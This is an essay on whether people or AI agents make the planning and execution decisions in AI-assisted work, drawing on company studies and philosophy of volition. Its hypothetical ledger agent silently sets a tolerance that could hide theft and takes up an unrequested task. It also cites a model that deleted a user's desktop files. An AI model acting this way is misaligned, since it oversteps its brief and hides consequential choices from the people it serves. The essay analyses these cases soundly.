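# Volition and judgment in AI systems, and who decides in AI-assisted work

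## The claim, its terms, and how an AI agent carries out an instruction

People often name volition and judgment when they explain what remains for a person to do in work with artificial intelligence (AI). On a common account, repeated by programmers and by the companies that build AI systems, a person decides what is worth doing and judges the result, while the system carries out the instruction with some choice of method. Whether this account is true has become a more pressing question with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with other software so that they can take many steps towards a goal someone has set. The question is harder to answer than it looks because the account does not distinguish between who makes a decision, who is able to make it, and who ought to answer for it.

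### A request to reconcile two ledgers

Suppose an accountant has two ledgers of the same transactions, one from head office and one from a branch. The branch should record as received whatever head office records as sent, so the ledgers should agree, but they never quite do. Reconciling them means pairing each entry in one with its counterpart in the other and explaining whatever is left over. The accountant opens an AI agent and types, "Write a script that reconciles these two ledgers." A script is a short program, and she wants one that will still work next month.

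The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. The model handles text as tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Its rules for picking the next token come from training, and nobody wrote them down. During training, computers repeat a simple adjustment to the model's internal numbers an enormous number of times, each time to improve its score. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He adds that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

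Training also shapes how a model behaves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that the models may still depart from it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. So before the accountant types anything, the model already has many dispositions that neither she nor her employer chose.

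The program around the model, often called the harness, places her request in a longer text, the prompt, before the model receives it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that determines how much weight it should carry. In descending order, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). The developer is whoever builds a product on top of the model. Anthropic calls such businesses operators, and says Claude has to weigh the wishes of Anthropic, the operator and the end user.

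In the ledger case, suppose the operator is a firm that sells accounting software, and its standing instruction is that the agent must never alter an original ledger file. The prompt contains that instruction, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and, at the end, the accountant's one sentence. If these items conflict, the agent should follow the one from the higher authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no developer or user can override, from a larger set of defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else.

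The loop begins when the model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. A tool is software that the harness runs on request. The model needs tools because it can only output text and cannot open a file itself. Here, its first output is a request to read the top twenty lines of each ledger. The harness checks that the rules permit this, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt through the model again.

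This time the prompt contains the column names and the date formats, and the model produces a draft script with a request to run it. The run pairs most of the entries and leaves 41 unmatched. That number goes back into the prompt, and the model requests the 41 entries. In 29 of them, the two amounts differ by a few cents because of a currency conversion. In eight, the dates are a day or two apart. The other four have no counterpart. The model rewrites the script so that two entries match if their amounts are within five cents and their dates within three days, and the next run leaves only those four unmatched. The model then produces a message with no tool call, reporting that the script works and that four entries need attention. That message ends the loop and returns control to the accountant.

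Real sessions look much like this. Anthropic's documentation for programmers describes one in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. Bigger jobs can take dozens of tool calls in sequence, and Bolin writes that hundreds are possible.

Permissions are one of several features of the system that affect who decides what. A person or an operator can approve some tool calls in advance and block others. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another way or reports that it cannot continue. Such a rule would block an attempt to "correct" the branch's ledger, but it would not affect the five-cent tolerance, which is only a number in a script that the agent was permitted to write.

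Memory also affects how an agent carries out an instruction. Within a session, the model works from the prompt, and when the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness includes with every request. If the accountant had said at the start that December's entries should stay out, that instruction could have been lost during a long job without anyone deciding to drop it.

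The loop runs until the model stops requesting tools, unless it first reaches a user's limit on steps or spending. Such a limit is a sensible precaution with open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. "Judges" is Anthropic's word, and it leaves open whether the model has judgment in the sense that people claim for themselves.

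### Three kinds of decision

The example contains decisions about what to do, how to do it, and whether the result is good enough. The accountant decided that the ledgers needed reconciling, and that this was a better use of the afternoon than chasing unpaid invoices. The agent decided which commands to run and how to lay out the script. Both helped decide whether the result was good enough. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a task as three overlapping phases, in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, so the agent has already done some checking before the person sees anything. The accountant then has to decide whether to accept a script that leaves four entries unreconciled.

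The common account fits fairly well so far, but it fits the five-cent tolerance badly, because the tolerance determines which differences count as errors. A programmer reading the script might pass over it as a detail of method. If someone at the branch has been skimming three cents from every payment, the first version of the script would have listed those payments, and the second omits them. A planning decision settles what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. An execution decision settles how to carry out a chosen plan, such as which file to change or which command to run. The agent therefore made a planning decision when it set the tolerance.

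It could do so because the instruction was underspecified, meaning that several different results would have satisfied it. Nearly every instruction is like this, and the companies plan for it. OpenAI wants a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while controlling side effects, partly by favouring steps that can be undone and avoiding nasty surprises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a user wants a desktop cleaned up and the assistant deletes the files on it. An agent can also ask for the missing details, since, as Bolin notes, the message that ends the loop may be a question to the user. Asking "How large a difference matters to you?" would have handed the planning decision back to the user.

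In Anthropic's session, the user's tests supplied a rule for when the work was finished. The accountant supplied no such rule, so someone had to decide how much difference was too much. Unlike adding up a column, that decision requires judgment, which is the capacity to decide what matters in a case, and whether a result is good enough, when no rule settles it.

Volition is the capacity to form ends of one's own and to set oneself to pursue them. The accountant shows it when she decides to get the books right and starts work on them. The agent also works towards an end, and on the way it took up smaller ones, such as finding out why 41 entries had no match, but those served the goal the accountant had set. The hard part of the definition is "of one's own", and a goal does not become the agent's own merely because no person typed it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models,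 proposes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left that out because one model can already set goals for another.

Agency, the broadest of these terms, is the capacity to act for goals. It comes in kinds and degrees, and it need not include volition or moral responsibility. Moral agency is the kind that makes a being fit to bear responsibility for what it does. In "AI agent", the word "agent" is an engineering label for a program with a certain structure, and using it implies nothing more about the program.

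### The claim in its holders' words

The Recurse Center runs six- and twelve-week retreats for programmers, with no teachers or curriculum. In 2025 its staff wanted a considered view of AI, so they consulted more than a dozen former participants, picked partly for their disagreements. The resulting *Developing our position on AI* defines volition as "your ability to make decisions and act on them", which includes setting your own goals and choosing what matters. It says that language models are good at fast answers but "not good at knowing what questions you care about", or at knowing which answers mean something, and adds, "Only you can do that." On judgment, it quotes a former participant who values programmers able to say no, such as someone who looks at a confident output and says "these numbers seem off".

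The people the Center consulted flatly disagreed about what the models could do. One mostly reviewed code that agents and non-technical colleagues had produced, while others had found the models confident and nearly always wrong. They agreed that programmers still need to understand what they build. The remark about what models are not good at is therefore the Center's own reflection, not a tested finding. The Center's main argument is about education. It holds that volition grows with exercise, as a muscle does, and that learners who hand over their choices lose that exercise. This would still be a good argument if models became excellent at guessing what a learner cares about.

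OpenAI's version appears in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), which announced that the company now had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the announcement, "People still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue", and decide when to enlarge, halt or release a system. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeats the point about priorities and results.

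This is a company's account of itself, and the data beside it are only indirect evidence on the matter. OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produce by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that text. But a planning decision can be as short as "within five cents", which would barely affect a count of tokens.

### Three readings

People who make this claim may be describing present practice, advancing a thesis about what AI systems are or can do, or stating a norm about who should decide. OpenAI describes practice when it reports who sets priorities in its research organisation. Records and interviews could confirm or refute that, for one workplace at one time. Willison advances a thesis when he writes that people can form their own goals and intentions and act on them, while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Experiments bear on that thesis, and so does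 philosophy about what makes a goal one's own.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, support the norm in *Built for broad benefit*: "A key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing." They do not want systems that replace human judgment about what matters, and they think that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They do not claim that machines could not do the deciding. If anything, they assume that machines might, since there is little point in warning against something impossible. The Recurse Center gives both readings within a few lines. It states a thesis, "Only you can do that," and then a norm, that people should let the tools add to their agency and never replace it.

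Evidence for one reading of the claim does not support the next. If OpenAI's report is accurate, it shows who sets the priorities but not whether an AI agent could. Similarly, an accounting firm's rule that only partners sign the accounts shows very little about the competence of its juniors. OpenAI does not appear to regard the current arrangement as permanent, since its description includes the word "still" and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jeremy Kahn's *Fortune* report, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), describes that planned system as one that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI says only that it would work under human supervision.

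The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if Willison is right that AI agents form no goals of their own, the five-cent tolerance still came from the agent. A system without volition can make decisions that a person would have wanted to make, so even a long list of such decisions would not show that it has volition.

Norms also need separate support. Willison reproduces a well-known IBM training slide from 1979, according to which a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. This ban would apply even to a computer that made better decisions than any manager, so evidence of rising ability does not affect the argument. The argument needs the further premise that nobody should make a management decision unless others can hold them accountable for it. One can doubt that premise, because a firm might let the software decide and hold a named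 manager to account for the outcome. Answerability (being the one who can properly be asked to justify a decision and bear its consequences) would then stay with a person even though the software made the decision.

A norm also doesn't guarantee the practice. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", but it acknowledges that the Model Spec is partly a target, because training can lag behind the document or teach something the company did not intend. On the same day that OpenAI reported that people set its priorities, Pachocki warned that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives". The report and the warning are compatible if the report describes one company in 2026 and the warning is a forecast about AI systems more widely. They conflict only if the report is taken to mean that AI systems cannot have objectives.

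Sometimes an outsider cannot tell which reading lies behind a decision. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous research system by March 2028. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the research by that date, "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported the change and left open whether the reasons were technical or societal. Likewise, an accountant might keep the final check for herself because she doubts the agent can spot a bad entry, or because she thinks a person should sign the books. The arrangement looks the same in either case, but only the first reason weakens as the agent gets better at spotting bad entries.

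## Which decisions people make and which the agent makes

The accountant's request, "Write a script that reconciles these two ledgers", does not settle how large a difference to tolerate, how far apart two dates may be, what to do when an entry has several possible matches, whether one payment at head office may match two part-payments at the branch, or what the script should print at the end. Suppose each of these five points has three sensible options. For dates, the script might require the same day, allow three days, or allow anything within the month. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different results consistent with her request.

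Many of the 243 scripts would give her the same answer this month. If nobody split a payment in April, the rule for split payments has no effect. But she wanted a script that would still work next month, and scripts with different rules for split payments will give different answers once someone splits a payment in May.

The options also interact, so even the layout of the printout, which looks like the most trivial item on the list, can determine whether the tolerance is safe. In the version the agent wrote, the five-cent tolerance hides an employee who skims three cents from every payment. If the script also printed the total of the differences it had accepted, she would probably catch the thief anyway, because rounding errors go in both directions and roughly cancel, while skimming always leaves the branch short.

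Many choices about method can be left to the agent, but not all of them. The accountant won't care what the agent named its variables, but she may care what tolerance it used. To tell which choices she can leave to the agent, she has to ask whether a different choice would have given her a result she would mind.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task in which the engineer left the method open but the result was easy to check. A routine upgrade at the company had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option behind the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The engineer had prescribed none of these steps, but anyone could tell whether the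 fix had worked by checking whether the jobs still crashed. Anthropic claims more generally that in engineering people supply the goal, but "they no longer need to supply the method". The accountant had supplied only part of a goal, because the tolerance is part of what "reconciled" means.

She could have given more detail. Each point she settles divides the number of possible scripts by three, so specifying the tolerance leaves 81, and specifying the dates as well leaves 27. To get down to one, she would have to think of all five points in advance and settle them, but people often discover what they want only when they see a draft that gets it wrong. Leaving nothing at all open would mean writing out the whole script in English.

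### Who decided what in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who makes such decisions in real work. It covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the individual transcripts instead of researchers. The model listed all the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. The results for each session were the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

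On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. This simplifies the figures, since Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions.

The person's share of planning decisions in the ledger session would be lower than average. The accountant made two of the five, which were to reconcile the books, to do it with a script, to forgive five cents, to allow three days, and to stop with four entries unexplained. This count assumes that the classifier recognises the tolerance as planning, which it might not. Anthropic defines "what code to write" as execution and "what counts as done" as planning, and a line of code that sets the tolerance at five cents is both. A classifier that looks only at the form of the decision will label it execution. The same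 error could hide a planning decision by the user, but since the agent writes most of the code, it probably hides more of the agent's.

Anthropic also measured how much Claude does in response to each prompt. A typical session has about four turns, and Claude takes around ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average exceeds 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and 500 in about one in 2,300. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself.

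A long run of actions doesn't necessarily mean that the person has stopped directing the work. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Apparently the agent runs for a long time both when a person has left the planning to it and when a person has planned well enough that it doesn't need to ask for more direction.

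Factors other than expertise explain part of the gap between novices and experts. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a 140% difference in the raw figures.

The scale is also narrower than the word "expertise" suggests. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case it mishandles at the end of the month. The accountant with the two ledgers, by contrast, typed one sentence. She may have thirty years of experience, but almost none of it would affect her rating, because the classifier rates only what a person shows in the session. To some extent,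 then, people rate as experts on this scale by writing down their planning decisions.

The reliability of the 70% and 20% figures depends mostly on the model that did the classifying. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did include changes to code. It also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions. But no automatic record shows who made a decision, and Anthropic concedes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard. One Claude model is therefore judging which of another Claude model's choices were meaningful enough to list. Anthropic also sells the product, so it benefits commercially from a finding that customers stay in command while the agent does the work. The finding could still be correct. Anthropic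 has published the full text of its classifiers, and outsiders could run them on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions.

A more serious limit is that the study leaves out sessions in which nobody was there to decide. Automated pipelines often call Claude Code with a single prompt and no conversation. Anthropic excluded these sessions, along with use through other companies' programming environments, and acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of the activity. The 70% therefore describes the setting in which people have the most opportunity to make planning decisions. The figure also doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of work, because programmers often have tests that quickly show whether something works, while most other people don't. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic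 analysis, which found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the tool calls agents made through the company's public API.

### Fifteen decisions out of fifty

In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a person who made exactly the average share of each kind would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions. That is 15 of the 50, or 30%, and the agent would make the other 35.

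The 30% depends heavily on how finely someone divides the work, so it doesn't establish that the agent is in charge. If the classifier groups the 40 execution decisions into 10, the person makes 7 + 2 = 9 of 20, or 45%. If it splits them into 190, she makes 7 + 38 = 45 of 200, or 22.5%, even though the session is the same. With these two averages, her overall share can fall anywhere between 20% and 70%, and it moves towards 20% as the execution decisions are divided more finely. Anthropic divides the work very finely when it monitors the agents on its own systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August 2026 alone.

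Counting more finely would not help much, because some decisions matter more than others. An accounting partner who tells a junior to audit a client and signs the result makes two of the thousands of decisions in the audit. She is still in charge, because she can overrule anything the junior decides, the junior can't overrule her, and the junior works to standards she chose or accepted.

The accountant has that kind of authority, though, only if she knows there is something to overrule. If she had written "use your judgment about small differences", she would have let Claude choose the tolerance. But she wrote nothing about it and may never learn that it exists. A count that attributes the tolerance to Claude treats both cases alike, even though she delegated the decision only in the first.

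A better test of influence would be to change one decision, keep the others, and see whether the person would still accept the result. Renaming a variable would make no difference to her. Changing the tolerance from five cents to zero would send 29 entries back to her, and changing it to five dollars might get her dismissed. Running this test on 400,000 sessions would be very expensive, which is presumably one reason researchers count decisions instead.

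Anthropic's data give a rough indication of how much people's decisions matter. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as a passing test, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate users and above in sessions of similar work and value. The gap suggests that people's decisions are more than a formality. Some of it may come from the method, since a user who asks Claude to verify things earns a higher expertise rating and also produces more of the evidence that counts as verification. Tracking the gap over time could still be useful. Anthropic suggests that if it shrinks, models may be starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. This could happen without any change in the 70% figure.

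### Specified tasks, open goals and the choice of problem

Employers already rank decisions by importance when they choose whom to trust with them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its staff move through three levels of work. Early on, employees carry out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people choose the problem, for example by deciding what the team should build next quarter.

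The accountant could have made her request at any of these levels. If she had settled all five open points, it would have been a specified task. The request she typed was a goal that left the approach to the agent. Nobody asked whether the branch needs its own ledger, though a bookkeeper who did might save the firm more than any script could.

Anthropic thinks Claude already carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do. With each model release, the company asks the new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In these tests, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

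The evidence on designing an approach is good but less firm. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude Code, its success rate, as judged by another Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

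Anthropic still reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. Claude has improved somewhat on tests of research taste (skill at telling which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing), but the company says that "for now" people are better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up on an approach.

This placement supports the part of the common account in which people choose the problems, at least at Anthropic. But describing the agent as having *some choice of method* makes its part sound minor, and on Anthropic's ladder choice of method is most of an experienced engineer's job. "Which approach to take" is also a planning decision, so an agent that receives a goal and no approach makes planning decisions throughout its work, within a larger planning decision that somebody else made.

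Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, so everything else an agent does is mere assistance. It replies that AI rarely advances through a brilliant choice of question; mostly people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. This argument has some force as a claim about the speed of AI research, but it isn't relevant to who is in charge, because a few people could still set a company's direction even if nearly all its progress came from routine work.

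### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its work had moved from people to agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic's estimate for the first comes from a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. Mint reported that Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records of work.

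The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch divided an AI company's research work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each one from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. In Anthropic's version, AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3, the AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop.

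By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, with people directing it closely.

The word "leads" in AL4 can mislead, because a person who leads a project usually has a say in what the project is. AL4 requires only that the AI can take a high-level prompt and do most of the rest, which corresponds to designing an approach, so the 26% does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of what Anthropic worked on.

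An AI system chooses the problem only at AL5, where it would identify a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. But a system could easily do some of these things without the others. If agents in a laboratory proposed every project and a person approved each release, the work would stay below AL5, even though the agents had taken over the decision that people are commonly said to keep. A zero at AL5 is therefore weak evidence about who picks the problems.

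Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outside scrutiny has helped only a little so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure what to make of it.

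OpenAI measures time instead. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every human workday. If people did nothing but watch their agents, they could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes of attention, and they also have other work to do.

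The ratio shows how thinly people must spread their attention, but an hour of running time may involve many decisions or none that matter. Another OpenAI figure is more relevant to who decides. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so people were evidently directing the work along the way as well as setting it up. This figure, too, came from a classifier, and an intervention could be anything from a change of plan to a request to try again.

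### Consequential tasks

AI researchers are not typical users. A study from August 2026 covered roughly 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's general chat service, and Claude Code. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. This was especially common when they wanted professional guidance on legal and financial questions. Yet in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they typically adapted what it wrote.

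These two findings are compatible. A tenant can have an AI draft a letter to the landlord's lawyer, which is consequential, and still decide what the letter should demand. But the two percentages don't show how often people failed to set the direction in consequential conversations. If a little over half of the conversations were consequential and a little over a quarter were undirected, then all of the undirected ones could have been consequential, or hardly any. Only a breakdown of direction by stakes would settle this. The "nearly three-quarters" also doesn't confirm the 70% from Claude Code, since the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of decisions.

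The study has one advantage over Anthropic's own research: outsiders designed it. A Stanford group examined how people collaborate with Claude, while groups at Oxford and METR studied other questions. But the groups worked through Anthropic's platform and saw only aggregated results, after the company's privacy and legal reviews.

### Agents that start without being asked

In the examples so far, a person started each piece of work by typing something, but much of agents' work no longer starts that way. Suppose the accountant likes her script and schedules an agent to run it on the first of every month and explain any entries the script can't match. In June the agent starts work while she is on holiday. She still decided that the ledgers should be reconciled, because she set that goal for every month when she scheduled the work.

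She loses the chance to reconsider. If the branch moved to new software in May, she might have asked for something different in June, but the schedule keeps running her old instruction after the reasons for it have lapsed. The instruction was originally her decision, but nobody decided in June to keep following it.

An event can start an agent, just as a schedule can. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they go in. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Here too, people decided the agent's general purpose once, and the agent decides what to object to in each change.

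With a standing brief, it is harder to tell whether the agent has set itself a goal. Suppose the accountant writes, "Keep these two ledgers in order and tell me about anything that needs attention," and the agent runs every night. One night it finds that the branch has been using last quarter's exchange rates, and it starts to draft a new conversion table, which nobody asked for.

The accountant wants the ledgers in order, and the agent has taken on a second goal, replacing the table, as a way to get there. On Anthropic's ladder, it has chosen a problem, though a small one. How much of that choice was the accountant's depends on how much her brief had already specified, and the simplest way to find out is to show her the task. If she says "yes, obviously", the agent has worked out something her brief implied. If she says "I suppose so", the brief left the choice open and something else determined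 it, perhaps the model's training, the operator's instructions, or whatever was in the files that night. Her original request left open how to do one job, while the standing brief also leaves open which jobs to do, which to do first, and when to leave things as they are.

Agents can also receive their goals from other agents. Anthropic has described a system for building software in which one agent plans, another writes the program and a third evaluates it, over sessions that last several hours. In an earlier version, one agent turned a product specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent worked through them one at a time, so the coding agent got its goals from the first agent. Whether a decision counts as planning or execution depends on where one is in such a chain. Whoever ordered the product may see breaking the specification into tasks as a detail of execution, but it determines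 what the coding agent works on. When an evaluator is included, an agent also makes the first judgment of whether a feature is good enough to count as done.

In all these arrangements, the work traces back to something a person wrote. Defenders of the common account can fairly say that a person therefore set the goal, but this doesn't show that the agent has no goals of its own. An employee's projects also trace back to her employer's instructions, and nobody concludes from this that she has no goals of her own. A long chain of delegation doesn't show that an agent has acquired its own goals either. A vague brief passed through four agents may become a task that no person would recognise, much as a rumour can become a claim that nobody ever made.

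## What volition requires

When the agent found that the branch was using last quarter's exchange rates and began a new conversion table, it adopted a goal that nobody had typed in. Whether that was volition depends on what it takes to form a goal of one's own and commit to pursuing it. Philosophers developed several of the main accounts of volition with people in mind, long before language models existed, and these accounts differ on which of the two requirements is harder to meet.

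### Acting on a belief and a desire

In 1963, Donald Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason when her desire for something and her belief that a certain action will get it together cause her to take that action. He called this pair a "primary reason" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*).

Suppose the accountant wants the books to be right and believes that querying the branch's entries will help. She also wants to annoy the branch manager and believes the queries will do that too. She sends them. Either reason would make sense of what she did, but perhaps only one of them moved her, and it is hard to say what "moved her" means except that it caused her to act. According to a set of lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson's main argument was that there is no real alternative to this causal explanation.

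For an act to be intentional, a belief and a desire have to cause it in the right way. If the accountant wants to be rid of the branch's ledger, and the thought so unnerves her that her hand slips onto the delete key, her belief and desire have caused the deletion, but she did not delete the file intentionally. Similarly, an instruction never to delete the originals might make a model more likely to delete them simply because it contains the word "delete". The instruction would then be a cause of the deletion but not a reason for it.

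Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many AI agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a language model plus a text file called a memory stream, which starts with a backstory. The program adds what the character observes to the file, and the model picks out the important entries, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited people throughout the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plans.

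Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that, for such a character, to believe something is to have a sentence saying so in its file, and to desire something is to have a sentence there that begins "You desire that". They then check the proposal against the leading theories. If a desire is a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about, given one's beliefs, the party planner has one. It also has one if having a desire means that others can best make sense of one's behaviour by assuming it. Jerry Fodor's theory requires internal states that have meaning, have causal powers and behave roughly as common sense expects of beliefs and desires. The sentences in the file have meaning, and they influence what the character does.

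Some theories give a different answer. According to one, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system that feels nothing would desire nothing. Another ties mental states to the particular way human psychology works, which a text file does not share.

A sentence about a party steers the character only because training left the model disposed to act on such sentences, so the sentence and the disposition together are a better candidate for the desire than the sentence alone. One could object that these desires are only text in a prompt. That counts against treating the sentence itself as the desire. A shopping list that reads "eggs" does not want eggs, and if the wanting is anywhere, it is in the person who takes the list to the shop. But patterns in a brain would not want anything either if someone copied them onto paper, so the objection does not rule out a desire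 that consists of the text and the model's disposition to act on it.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. A person's wish to give a party is connected to other things she wants, such as keeping her friends, and it would remain if someone crossed out a line in her diary, whereas deleting one line could remove the character's wish. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model without the memory and planning around it has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

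The ledger agent plausibly meets Davidson's condition while it runs, because what it does depends on its goal and on what it has found out. If the accountant had asked it to merge the ledgers instead of reconciling them, it would have run different commands. If the folder had contained a memo about small thefts at the branch, a competent agent would have stopped accepting small differences, even with the same goal. But a waiter who brings the soup also acts on a belief and a desire, and Davidson's account applies whether or not the soup was the waiter's idea. The account explains how someone can pursue an end, but not what makes that end their own.

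### Wanting to have the desire

Harry Frankfurt took up that question in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider defines the terms in a teaching handout, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a certain desire be one's will. Late on a Friday, the accountant wants to finish the reconciliation and also wants to go home. If she wants the desire to finish to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition.

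Frankfurt called a being without any second-order volitions a wanton. To show why having them matters, he compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict sides with the desire not to take it, so he loses when the craving wins. The wanton addict takes no side, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him. Frankfurt thought that a desire becomes a person's own, in the sense that matters, when the person sides with it.

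Frankfurt allowed that a wanton, who does not care which of his wants he acts on, might still reason and deliberate very well about how to get what he wants. This matters for AI agents because most of the impressive evidence about them is evidence of reasoning towards a goal. The Anthropic agents that designed their own experiments on supervising stronger models could all have been wantons.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's method seems to make it almost too easy for an agent to qualify as having second-order volitions. If someone added the sentence "You wish that you cared more about accuracy than about speed" to a character's file, and the character then took more care, it would have a second-order desire on the same grounds as its first-order ones. But the sentence might work merely as another instruction to be accurate, in which case the character would not have gained a second-order desire.

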